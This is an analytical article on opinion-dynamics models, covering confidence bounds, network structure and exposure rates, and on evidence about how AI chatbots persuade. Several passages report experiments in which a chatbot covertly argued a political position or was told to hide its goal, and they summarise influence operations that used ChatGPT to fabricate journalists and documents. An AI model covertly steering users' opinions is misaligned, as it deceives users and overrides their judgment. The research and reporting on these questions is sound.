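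Repeated messages may also lose their force. In one part of their second experiment, Takács and colleagues found that students moved far less after receiving a persuasive message from their partner than they had after first seeing the partner's opinion. If students closed a fifth of the remaining gap each time (μ = 0.2), the second shift would be 80% as large as the first. They concluded that models with a constant rate of influence are questionable when the same people interact repeatedly. Balietti and colleagues found that readers felt less close to a writer after learning that they disagreed, and those who felt less close were less likely to move toward the writer's view. A second essay from the same writer might therefore have had less effect.

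Suspicion probably played a smaller part in the covert campaign. Participants were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But people noticed the open attempt at persuasion far more often, and it still moved them ten times as much as the covert campaign did.

The eight-week result therefore applies mainly to rare and brief remarks. Neither experiment tested the effect of many long, open conversations with a persuasive AI, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research.

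### What a survey after one conversation leaves unmeasured

An average shift in opinion does not determine the cut-off ε, because it does not show how many people moved. To find ε, researchers would need to compare people at many starting distances and count how many did not move at all, as Takács and colleagues did.

These experiments also expose people to opposing views they would often avoid otherwise. A committed opponent may respond to a 14-minute conversation in a paid study but never start one at home. The confidence bound could therefore describe whom people choose to listen to reasonably well, even though it is a poor description of how they respond once they are listening. Testing this would require an experiment that lets participants choose their sources or leave a conversation at any time.

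The exposure share, p, is unknown because in experiments the researchers decide how often participants meet the AI. Velez and colleagues came closer to measuring exposure in ordinary use. Their chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, although they had instructed it to look for openings and paid people to use it. They also cite Anthropic as reporting that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026.

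Even these figures do not determine p, which also depends on how often people discuss the issue with each other. Over eight weeks, the chatbot argued its side in an average of 1.2 conversations per participant in the covert group. If the average participant also talked about basic income with friends once a week, the chatbot would account for about 13% of their conversations on the subject, or about 38% if they talked with friends only once a month.

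These AI experiments also did not measure how strongly participants influenced other people, which makes the fading of the effect hard to interpret. Suppose an AI moves one person by 12.9 points, and that person then talks with six friends who hold the opinion he or she held before. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, these conversations preserve the group's average, so if all seven end up agreeing, each will have moved by about 1.8 points. A researcher who surveyed only the first person would find that most of the effect had disappeared, although the group's total shift would still be 12.9 points.

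If the person had forgotten the AI's arguments, a survey months later could give almost the same result, but the friends' opinions would not have changed. Hackenburg and colleagues' figure of 1.9 points is consistent with both cases, although the effect on the population differs about sevenfold between them. Researchers would have to survey the friends too to distinguish the two cases.

Keijzer and colleagues put their estimates of individual influence into a simulated population and found that making content less personalized reduced polarization, where one might have expected an increase. They warn that findings about individuals can be misleading about a whole population unless researchers also base the model's other settings on data.

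## Unequal contacts and unequal exposure to the source

Experiments on individuals do not show how often each person hears a source in ordinary life or how many other people they talk with. The basic models assume that both are the same for everyone. With an equation for a very large population, a modeller can change one assumption at a time, which helps to show what each one does.

### An equation for the distribution of opinions

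Let P(x,t) be the density of opinions at time t, so that the share of people with opinions between x and x + dx is P(x,t) dx. If opinions start evenly spread from 0 to 1, P starts at 1 everywhere in that range. As in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, one random pair meets at each step. One unit of time is again N/2 steps, so each person has one conversation per unit on average.

People leave opinion x when they meet someone within ε of it. The rate is the density at x times the share of the population in range:

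departures = P(x,t) × ∫ P(y,t) dy, over all y within ε of x

Other people arrive at x. Someone at y lands there after meeting a partner at z if y + μ(z − y) = x, which means that the partner must be at y + (x − y)/μ. The two influence each other only if x is within με of y, so

arrivals = (1/μ) × ∫ P(y,t) P(y + (x − y)/μ, t) dy, over all y within με of x

The factor 1/μ appears because a person covers only a share μ of the distance to the partner. Partners anywhere in an interval of width dx/μ therefore bring the person into the same interval of width dx. The density changes by the difference between the two flows:

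∂P(x,t)/∂t = arrivals − departures

Eli Ben-Naim, Paul Krapivsky and Sidney Redner derived this equation in 2003 for μ = 0.5. With that value, ε = 0.3 and an even starting distribution, people leave the opinion 0.5 at a rate of 0.6 and arrive at the same rate, so the density there doesn't change at first. At the opinion 0.15, only the 45% of people between 0 and 0.45 are in range. People leave at a rate of 0.45 but still arrive at a rate of 0.6, so the density there begins to rise. At 0, people leave at a rate of 0.3 and nobody arrives.

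### The source term

In Zheng and Porter's model, each step is a message with probability p and a conversation otherwise. In one unit of time, the average person hears p/2 messages and has 1 − p conversations, so the exposure share is p/(2 − p).

A person at y who is within ε of S moves to x = y + μ(S − y). Solving for y gives (x − μS)/(1 − μ). The message also squeezes people closer together by a factor of 1 − μ, which raises their density by 1/(1 − μ). The source therefore adds

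(p/2) × [P((x − μS)/(1 − μ), t)/(1 − μ) − P(x,t)]

The first part is an arrival and counts only if x is within (1 − μ)ε of S. The second is a departure and counts only if x is within ε of S. The full equation is

∂P(x,t)/∂t = (1 − p)(arrivals − departures) + source term

Multiplying both sides by x and integrating gives the speed at which the population's average opinion moves. The conversation part vanishes, because each conversation preserves the pair's average, and what remains is

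(pμ/2) × ∫ (S − y) P(y,t) dy, over all y within ε of S

If everyone shares one opinion x within range, this becomes (pμ/2)(S − x), and μ = 0.5 gives the factor p/4 in Zheng and Porter's one-cluster equation. In a population spread evenly over the scale, the source can initially have no effect on the average. With ε = 0.3, a source at 0.7 pulls up people with opinions between 0.4 and 0.7 but pulls down just as many between 0.7 and 1. It starts to raise the average only after conversation has brought more people into range from below than from above.

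### How people with few contacts get left behind

The equation assumes that anyone can meet anyone. *A generalised mean-field approximation for the Deffuant opinion dynamics model on networks* (Fennell, Burke and colleagues, 2020) tested the equation against simulations of 10,000 people with fixed contacts. One person in ten had 100 contacts and everyone else had 5. Opinions started evenly spread, with ε = 0.3 and μ = 0.5, and one random pair of contacts met at each step.

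With full mixing, where anyone can interact with anyone else, people gather in one central cluster near 0.5. Fennell and colleagues modelled a network in which most people had 5 contacts and the rest had 100. More than 20% of people stayed outside the central cluster, nearer the ends of the scale, and all of them had 5 contacts. When the majority had 25 contacts instead, the result looked much like full mixing.

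A person at 0.05 listens only to opinions below 0.35, which about 35% of the population hold at the start. With five random contacts, this person has a 12% chance of having none in range, but with 100 contacts the chance is practically zero. Averaged over the whole scale, however, only about 4% of people with five contacts start with nobody to listen to. Most of those left behind must therefore have contacts in range at first and lose them later.

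Poorly connected people with extreme opinions lose contacts who could influence them because well-connected people change their opinions first. Someone with 100 contacts takes part in 20 times as many conversations as someone with 5, and about 69% of a poorly connected person's contacts are well connected. Those contacts soon settle near 0.5, before a person at 0.05 has had much chance to talk with them, and are then too far away to influence that person. Dubovskaya, Fennell and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Mean-Field Approximation for Deffuant Opinion Dynamics on Networks*, calculated the lag between the two groups. By the time people with five contacts had taken part in three or four conversations, the density of well-connected people at 0.5 had almost tripled, while that of poorly connected people was still close to its starting value.

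To repair the equation, Fennell and colleagues gave each group its own density. If P_k is the density among people with k contacts, q_l is the share of people with l contacts, and c is the average number of contacts, then

∂P_k/∂t = Σ (k/c) × (l q_l/c) × (arrivals − departures), summed over all l

The arrivals and departures are the same integrals as before, except that the partner's opinion comes from P_l. The person has k/c conversations per unit of time, and l q_l/c is the chance that the partner has l contacts. With c at 14.5, a well-connected person has 6.9 conversations per unit of time and a poorly connected one has about a third of one. The corrected equation matched the simulations well, including for the people left near the ends of the scale.

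The equation still assumes that contacts are reshuffled at every step. If everybody has exactly five contacts, k/c and l q_l/c both equal 1 and the correction disappears, even though some people would have five friends who are all out of range and no new ones to replace them. The reshuffling also affects what happens to people after they lose touch. In one simulation by Fennell and colleagues, they ended up alone or with one or two others. In the long-run solutions that Dubovskaya and colleagues calculated, poorly connected people instead formed small clusters of their own, because in the equation any two of them can eventually meet.

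### Communities that rarely mix

Whom people know matters as well as how many people they know. Fennell and colleagues simulated two equal communities, with starting opinions spread widely around 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other. In one case, where 9% of a typical person's contacts were in the other community, the two communities settled on separate opinions, although the same people would have reached agreement under full mixing.

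A version of the equation with one density per community predicted the split. It also predicted that the communities stay apart if fewer than about 22% of contacts cross between them, and agree if more do. In simulations, they stayed apart at 17% and agreed at 29%, as predicted. The 22% threshold is specific to these starting opinions and to ε = 0.3, and a wider bound would presumably lower it.

Fennell and colleagues then used four real networks: friendships in a karate club of 34 people, 105 political books linked by Amazon customers buying them together, and voting records from two sessions of the US House of Representatives. In all four, the community version correctly predicted whether the simulated opinions would split or converge. The fully mixed equation was right only for the House of 1969–1971, where members of different parties voted together almost as often as members of the same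 party. These tests only compared the approximations with simulations. The connections were real, but Fennell and colleagues drew the starting opinions at random around values they had chosen for each community, and the links between books do not represent conversations.

Neither correction removes the error caused by small populations. For the karate club, the community version was further from the simulated distribution than the fully mixed equation after about 3.5 conversations per person, even though only the community version predicted two camps. In artificial networks with 9% of contacts between communities, the community version was less accurate than the fully mixed equation after ten conversations per person in a population of 100, but more accurate in populations of 1,000 and 10,000.

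Fennell and colleagues attribute this to the assumption of an infinite population. In the equation, clusters narrow toward sharp spikes, but in small populations they probably form in a slightly different place each time. With 17 people in each cluster, a cluster's average starting opinion varies by about 0.05 from run to run, so averaging over many runs blurs the spikes. For a school or a workplace, the equation can predict how many clusters will form and roughly where, but not how many people will hold a particular opinion at a particular time.

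### The spacing of clusters

Dubovskaya and colleagues used the same equations to improve the rule that a population forms about 1/(2ε) clusters. They began with an even distribution, added a small ripple to it, and calculated whether the ripple would grow. For a ripple of length λ, let w = 2πε/λ. Its growth rate, divided by 2ε, is

4 sin(w/2)/w − sin(w)/w − 1

This is largest at w = 2.79, where the ripple's length is about 2.25ε. Peaks in the density therefore form a little more than 2ε apart, and each becomes a cluster. Counting the peaks that fit on the scale gives about

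0.89/(2ε) + 0.11

clusters. At ε = 0.05 the formula gives nine, and so do the cluster positions that Dubovskaya and colleagues found by solving the equation numerically for small bounds. The older rule gives ten. The difference grows as ε shrinks, but it hardly matters at the bounds of 0.2 or more in most of the models with a source.

The method fails when ε is above about 0.29. It covers only the part of the scale more than ε from either end, which is just 0.4 wide at ε = 0.3. Ripples short enough to fit in that part die out, so the analysis wrongly predicts that opinions stay evenly spread. In the full equation, people near the ends move inward and start a central cluster.

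Differences in the number of contacts barely changed the fastest-growing ripple, so the large clusters form about the same distance apart whether or not some people are better connected than others. The analysis misses the small clusters made up only of poorly connected people. The large clusters held 4 to 20 times as many people, but the small ones are needed to identify who is left out of a consensus.

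### A source that reaches people directly

Neither Fennell and colleagues nor Dubovskaya and colleagues included a source in their models, so the effects described here are inferences from the models' rules, not simulation results.

Suppose a source reaches everyone equally often, however many contacts they have. In the first network, with p = 0.1, the same stream of messages makes up very different shares of people's contacts:

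| | People with 5 contacts | People with 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per unit of time | 0.31 | 6.2 |
| Messages per unit of time | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exposure share | 14% | 0.8% |

The fully mixed equation would give everyone an exposure share of about 5%. Only the source can still influence someone whose contacts are all out of range.

A moderate source could bring such people back. With ε = 0.3 and μ = 0.5, a person at 0.10 is too far from the central cluster at 0.5 to be influenced by it. One message from a source at 0.35 moves them to about 0.23, within range of the cluster, where most of their contacts already are. A source at 0.5 could also reconnect the two communities. Their starting opinions average about 0.29 and 0.71, too far apart to influence each other but both within range of the source. One message to each side would leave them only 0.21 apart on average.

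If a one-sided source at 0.75 starts broadcasting after the central cluster has formed, it can influence the cluster at 0.5 and the people stranded near the top of the scale, but not those stranded below 0.2. As the cluster moves toward 0.75, it gets further from the people at the bottom. The fully mixed equation would predict that nearly everyone ends at the source's position, but in this network about one person in ten, half of those outside the central cluster, would stay near the bottom of the scale.

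These examples depend on the sharp cut-off, which the experiments on individuals do little to support. If people sometimes respond to opinions far from their own, their old contacts can also bring them back. But poorly connected people would still hear less from friends and so relatively more from the source, and their friends would have fewer chances to undo its effect.

In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, a source doesn't shift the population's average opinion any further by targeting the best-connected people. Conversations don't change that average, so shifting a person with 100 contacts by 0.1 adds exactly as much to it as shifting a person with five by the same amount. The better-connected person's shift spreads sooner, but their contacts also pull them back sooner. The model can't represent a popular commentator who influences followers without being influenced in return, as a zealot does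 in the voter model.

### Private conversations and public broadcasts

In Carletti and colleagues' model, everyone hears each message at the same time. A chatbot's answer, by contrast, reaches one person, whose friends learn of it only if that person mentions it.

In a group whose members talk often, the difference between one broadcast and many separate conversations may be small. Suppose 100 people share the opinion 0.5, the source is at 0.3, and μ = 0.5, so each contact with the source moves a person halfway toward it. One broadcast moves everyone to 0.4. If the source instead has 100 separate conversations with randomly chosen members, and each shift spreads through the group before the next conversation, the group ends at about 0.42.

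The average opinion moves less when the same few people have all the conversations. Take 100 people who never discuss the issue with each other. If each has one conversation that closes 20% of the gap to the source, the average gap closes by 20%. If ten people have ten such conversations each, they close 89% of their own gap, but the average gap closes by only 9%. When each conversation closes only 1% of the gap, concentration hardly matters, because even frequent users stay far from the source and later conversations move them nearly as much as the first. The loss is also smaller if people do discuss the issue with friends. When friends pull a frequent user back toward the old opinion, the next conversation moves that user further, and the friends have also moved a little toward the source.

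A modeller can represent unequal exposure by replacing p/2 in the equation with a separate rate for each group. Surveys give some idea of how much these rates would differ. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people in its international survey used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% called AI their main source of news. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and it was 19% among people extremely interested in news, compared with 7% among those who were not very interested.

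Use also varied with political position. About 16% of people who described themselves as very left-wing and 15% of those very right-wing used chatbots for news weekly, which the Reuters Institute attributes partly to their greater interest in news. The exposure rate would therefore be highest near the two ends of a left–right scale, where people are hardest to draw toward the middle in bounded-confidence models. A chatbot might help draw them in, but only if it expressed moderate views instead of agreeing with its user.

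American surveys likewise show that most people rarely or never get news from AI chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reported that 75% of adults never did in August 2025, while 9% did at least sometimes. In July 2026, Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* put those figures at 61% and 19%. The two organisations may have reached different kinds of people, so the difference may not reflect rapid growth. Press Gazette noted that the Reuters Institute's survey found no rise in the US or the UK.

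Far more people use chatbots for other purposes. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) summarises another Pew survey, in which 49% of American adults had used a chatbot by 2026, up from 33% in 2024. These people could come across political content without looking for it. In a May 2026 survey by the polling firm Change Research, 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, but caucusai, in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, expected many more to see AI-written summaries in Google searches. AI that edits people's posts (covered in a later section) could also reach readers who never open a chatbot.

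### What people ask chatbots about politics

Records of actual conversations suggest that politics is a small part of chatbot use, and that few political conversations involve argument. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 4.3 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025. Politics came up in 3.9% of them, under a broad definition that included questions about benefits, courts and official forms. In the largest collection, WildChat, elections and voting accounted for only 4.8% of the political conversations.

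Users asked for information or an explanation in 65% of the political messages. Another 13% involved drafting text and 12% processing documents. Users expressed an opinion or made an argument in only 9%. In WildChat, 3.3% of conversations were political, and users gave an opinion in 8.2% of those, or about one in 370 of all conversations.

A person who asks what a tax proposal would do can change their opinion without stating one, so counts of stated opinions don't measure influence. The counts do show that long policy debates, like those in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, are far from typical use. But politics came up more often in longer conversations, rising from 2.6% of WildChat conversations with a single user message to 12.4% of those with eleven or more. A few talkative users may therefore account for much of the exposure.

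The conversations that other people can see are unusual. In a collection of chats that users shared through public links, 19% were political, and a quarter of the political messages expressed an opinion or made an argument. Zu warns that none of the collections is a representative sample of AI users. The collections are better evidence of how exposure varies between settings than of average exposure.

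### Campaigns that few people notice, and some that many do

A covert campaign has to find its own audience, and many fail. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting a supposed research institute in Israel. The posts typically drew few views. The campaign did better on Telegram, where a dozen channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each and focused on Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye.

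At most about 240,000 people followed the channels, even if no one followed more than one, which is 0.04% of the more than 600 million people in the five countries. If every follower moved by 0.1 toward the channels' position and the effect never faded, the average opinion in those countries would move by 0.00004. OpenAI also found no evidence that a Chinese campaign against American data centres, which it exposed in June 2026, had spread meaningfully beyond the campaign's own accounts.

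Two campaigns described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) had more success through other people's publications. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. The number of AI-written texts was therefore a poor guide to the number of readers, because one article that an editor chose to print could matter more than a hundred comments.

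The Russian operators ran a front organisation in Latin America and hired local researchers, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to provoke fact-checks and official denials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated this operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. The scale ranks campaigns by how far they spread, not by how many minds they change. OpenAI had put the campaign with the Telegram channels at the lower end of Category 3.

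A denial also complicates exposure, because someone who first hears a false claim from an official who rejects it receives the campaign's message and an opposing one together. In the equation, that would be a contact with a source at a different S, which could move the person away from the campaign's position.

Commercial publishers can reach more people than many of these covert operations. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a business that uses paid actors and AI-written scripts to make nearly identical videos attacking Democrats, which reach millions of viewers. Such differences in reach are normal online. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small fraction of content receives most of the engagement on platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and that pages with few followers sometimes outperform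 established outlets. The exposure rate of a typical campaign is therefore close to zero, while the average depends on a few that spread widely. Giving every campaign the average rate in a model would overestimate exposure to most of them and badly underestimate exposure to the ones that succeed.

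## Openness to persuasion that varies and changes

Two people who hear the same message equally often may respond differently because one is more open to persuasion. A person's openness can also change after a good or bad experience with the source. The basic models leave out both possibilities by giving everyone the same fixed ε and μ.

### Populations with two confidence bounds

In *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics*, Pineda and Buendía simulated 1,000 people, half with a confidence bound of ε₁ and half with ε₂. The source's opinion stayed at 1, the top of the scale, and μ was 0.5. At each step, one random person heard from the source with probability m and otherwise met another person. An m of 0.1 gives an exposure share of about 5%, and an m of 0.6 gives about 43%.

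Each person applies their own bound, so one person can influence another without being influenced in return. Suppose an open-minded person at 0.56, with a bound of 0.4, meets a closed-minded person at 0.90, with a bound of 0.2. They are 0.34 apart, so the first moves to 0.73 and the second doesn't move. The pair's average rises from 0.73 to 0.815. When everyone has the same bound, conversations never change the average, but in a mixed population they can move it toward the opinions of closed-minded people.

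If people hear only from the source (m = 1), the source persuades a share (ε₁ + ε₂)/2 of the population, so the result depends only on the average bound. Opinions start evenly spread, so a share ε₁ of one half of the population and a share ε₂ of the other half start within range. With bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, the source persuades 30% of people.

When people also talk to each other, the average is no longer enough to predict the outcome. Pineda and Buendía ran each combination of bounds from 100 random starting distributions and counted how often the source persuaded more than half of the population. Unless the bounds were large, the source usually failed when the two groups' bounds were nearly equal and did better when they were clearly different. It also failed when one group's bound was close to zero. That group's opinions hardly moved, so they stayed scattered and pulled the more open-minded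 people in different directions.

Closed-minded people who started near the source helped it most. They moved toward it and ignored people in the middle, who would otherwise have pulled them back. Open-minded people further away still listened to this closed-minded group and followed it. Its members act much like zealots, although nobody recruited them. Closed-minded people in the centre have the opposite effect, because they keep open-minded people there.

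A very strong source could do worse than a weaker one. With bounds of about 0.45 and 0.25, the source won a majority less often at m = 0.6 than at m = 0.1. Clusters form quickly when bounds are this wide, so a frequent source can split the population early, as in Carletti and colleagues' model. At the extreme of m = 1, the source would win only 35% of people. When both bounds were small, clusters formed more slowly and stronger sources did better.

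Pineda and Buendía also tried a version based on the Hegselmann–Krause model. At m = 0.6, the source rarely won a majority with any pair of bounds they showed. But their measure counts only majorities, so a source that won 45% of people every time would score zero.

### Why the average bound misleads

The two people at 0.56 and 0.90 have an average bound of 0.3. If a modeller gives both of them that bound, the person at 0.90 ends at the source's position of 1. The person at 0.56 never moves, because the other person is 0.34 away and the source is 0.44 away, both farther than the bound allows.

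With their actual bounds of 0.4 and 0.2, the source can win both people over. After they talk, the open-minded person is at 0.73, only 0.27 from the source, so later messages can still persuade them. This fails if the source reaches the closed-minded person twice before the two talk, because that person is then at 0.975, too far from the open-minded person to influence them.

The same error appears in whole populations, even without a source. Pineda and Buendía solved mean-field equations with a separate density for each group. The table compares their results with the number of clusters that the 1/(2ε) rule gives for the average bound.

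| Bounds of the two halves | Average bound | Large clusters predicted from the average | Large clusters in the mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 and 0.10 | 0.16 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.22 and 0.06 | 0.14 | 3 | 2 |

In the first population, closed-minded people in the centre attracted the open-minded, who then drew in closed-minded people from both sides. Neither group would have reached agreement alone, since both bounds are below 0.27, the usual threshold for agreement. In the second population, closed-minded people near the ends of the scale pulled two clusters outward.

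Pineda and Buendía also gave each person an individual bound, with an average of 0.35 in every run with a source. When all the bounds were equal, the source had little effect. At m = 0.1, it often won a majority when the bounds were spread moderately, but not when they were spread very widely. Average openness alone was therefore not enough to predict the result.

Averages work better for the compromise rate, μ. If everyone in a group holds an opinion near x, one message to all of them moves the group's average opinion by the average μ times the distance from x to the source. The shift is the same whether everyone has a μ of 0.2 or half have 0.1 and half have 0.3, as long as the group's opinions stay close together and within range of the source.

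Experiments offer some evidence of such differences in μ. In the basic-income experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved initial supporters of the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and initial opponents by 0.22. But the AI argued against the policy to supporters and for it to opponents, so the difference may come from the arguments rather than the people.

### Openness that narrows through contact

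Openness itself can spread from person to person. Hegselmann made a second version of his model with radicals at 0.9, in which ordinary people average confidence bounds as well as opinions:

new ε = average ε of everyone within the person's current bound

Radicals never listen to anyone else, so their bound is 0, and each one within range lowers the average bound. If everyone had the same bound, averaging would change nothing.

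An ordinary person at 0.73 with a bound of 0.2 might have 21 ordinary people in range, including themselves. If 5 radicals are also in range, the person's bound falls to 21 × 0.2/26, or about 0.16. With 50 radicals, it falls to about 0.06. In the same step, the person moves closer to the radicals and still has them in range, but many of the moderates are now out of range.

Bounds also narrow for people who have never heard a radical. In the case with 5 radicals, a person at 0.61 has 20 people in range in the second round, and five of them now have a bound of 0.16, so the person's own bound falls to 0.19. As this continues, people in the middle stop listening to those who have moved toward the radicals, and the chain of influence breaks sooner.

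Fewer people become radical as a result. In Hegselmann's example with 5 radicals and a starting bound of 0.2, one fewer of the 50 ordinary people ended at 0.9 than with fixed bounds. In his wider set of runs, the sudden change to everyone becoming radical happened only at a much larger starting bound, whatever the number of radicals.

In Pineda and Buendía's model, closed-minded people with opinions near the source's helped the source because the open-minded people around them stayed open-minded. In Hegselmann's version, the contact that pulls people toward the radicals also makes those people less willing to listen to anyone whose opinion is far from their own.

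### Bounds that depend on past meetings

Li, Luo and Porter (2023), in *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds*, gave each pair of contacts a bound of their own, c, which changes whenever they meet:

if their opinions differ by less than c, then c becomes c + γ(1 − c)

otherwise, c becomes δc

Both γ and δ lie between 0 and 1. A large γ means a successful meeting makes the two people much more open to each other, and a small δ means an unsuccessful one makes them much less open. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, a bound of 0.2 rises to 0.28 after a success and falls to 0.10 after a failure.

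Li and colleagues proved that every pair's bound approaches either 0 or 1, provided that γ is above 0 and δ is below 1. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch version, this happens with probability 1. If two people end in different clusters, their bound approaches 0. Their bound can also approach 0 when they end with the same opinion, because others they both listen to have brought their opinions together.

In simulations of the Hegselmann–Krause version with 1,000 people, all connected to each other, adaptive bounds usually left fewer large clusters than fixed ones. When γ was at least 0.05, the population formed a single large cluster from every starting bound tested, even 0.02, though this could take up to 10,000 times as many rounds as with fixed bounds. Surprisingly, a smaller δ also tended to reduce the number of clusters. Li and colleagues suspect that people who quickly stop listening to some of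 their contacts have fewer conflicting opinions to average.

Their definition of consensus ignores any cluster with 1% of the population or less, so it can leave out many people. On a Facebook network of 14,917 people at one university, a γ of 0.005 or more always produced one large cluster. But with the lowest starting bound and δ at 0.9 or below, there were also more than 4,000 small clusters, which together must have contained at least a quarter of the people. Adaptive bounds also didn't always reduce the number of large clusters. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch version on a network of 379 scientists, they produced at least as many as fixed bounds did.

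The model has no source, but a modeller could add one and give each person a separate bound for it. Suppose a person with a bound of 0.2 is 0.25 from the source. The person ignores the first message, and with δ = 0.5 the bound falls to 0.10. If friends later bring the person to a distance of 0.15 from the source, the person would accept the next message under a fixed bound but not under the adaptive one. A source that broadcast too early would therefore lose listeners it could have won later. With δ = 0.99, the bound would shrink much more slowly, taking 69 ignored messages to halve.

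### Trust over repeated conversations

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing such a source-specific bound. In the first part of the experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI. The AI argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students learned which answer was correct.

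When the always-correct AI disagreed with a student, it persuaded the student 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% of the time in the fourth. The always-wrong AI's success rate fell from 56% to 35%. Students who didn't learn the correct answers could not adjust in this way. Across the experiments without feedback, people sided with a consistently wrong AI 48% of the time and a consistently correct one 38% of the time.

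Under Li and colleagues' rule, people become more open to anyone they have compromised with. The students instead needed to know whether the AI had been right. Jones and colleagues point out that such feedback may never arrive in politics, where many questions have no agreed answer. People's trust in a chatbot that argues about taxes might therefore not change with the quality of its advice.

In the voter model, these results would change the source's effective exposure share. The experiment can't show whether ε changed, because a question with only two answers has no scale of distance. But the odds that the AI would persuade a student fell by about 11% for each additional 10 points of confidence in their first answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. This fits, at least loosely, the interpretation of ε as a person's own uncertainty.

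*When AI Persuades* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI explanations. Trust in the next task tended to be lower after a longer streak of detected misleading explanations (a modest correlation of −0.28) and higher after a longer streak of correct ones (also modest, at 0.32).

Familiarity may also increase trust. In the four weeks before the covert campaign on basic income began, participants' trust in the chatbot platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues found a campaign effect of 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the platform and 0.021 among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect over the eight weeks, though the covert arguments were too rare to rule out growth.

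Longer repeated conversations would give a better test. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data on 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with the same AI about climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. The participants rated their trust in AI before each conversation and reported afterwards how far their opinion had changed, so researchers can check whether trust and reported opinion change rise together. But the study had no control group, and only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations. People who disliked the AI may have been more likely to leave, which would make trust appear to grow.

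### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Experiments suggest that knowing this does little to protect people from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. The message was labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

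Two other experiments used warnings. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers or others can prompt an AI to persuade and that it may present information selectively. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

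| Experiment | What participants learned | Effect on the shift in opinion | Parameter it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | No detectable change | None |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | They were talking to an AI | 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 without a label | None |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The AI's aim and instructions | 6.3 points, compared with 12.6 | μ for the source |
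| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be set up to persuade | 48% smaller | μ for the source |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT was biased against their party | 28% smaller | μ for the source, possibly ε |

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked with an AI. Labels may matter more for posts in a social media feed, where the author is less obvious. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, older people responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, so the average may hide differences between age groups.

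If the disclosure had narrowed ε instead of lowering μ, it should have had the most effect on people who started far from the AI's position. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that its effect depended on initial support for the policy, so a lower μ is the simpler explanation. However, the outcomes they mention in that test are anger and counterarguing, not the shift in opinion.

The message about party bias may have done more than lower μ. It reduced the share of people who completely abandoned their misconception from 34.4% to 22.1%. Some may have stopped considering the AI's position at all, as they would if that position had moved outside their bound. But they kept paying attention. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued back more.

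A modeller can't simply infer these changes from surveys of trust in AI. Orchinik and Rand's warning roughly halved persuasion without significantly reducing general trust in AI. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a role-playing exercise about how developers train language models. The exercise made people harder for an AI to persuade, but neither their trust in AI nor their self-reported knowledge of it explained the effect.

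Warnings could also reduce the exposure share, p. People who had read that ChatGPT was biased were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, so their experiment could not count people who would have refused to start. Outside a study, a warning could therefore reduce total persuasion by more than half.

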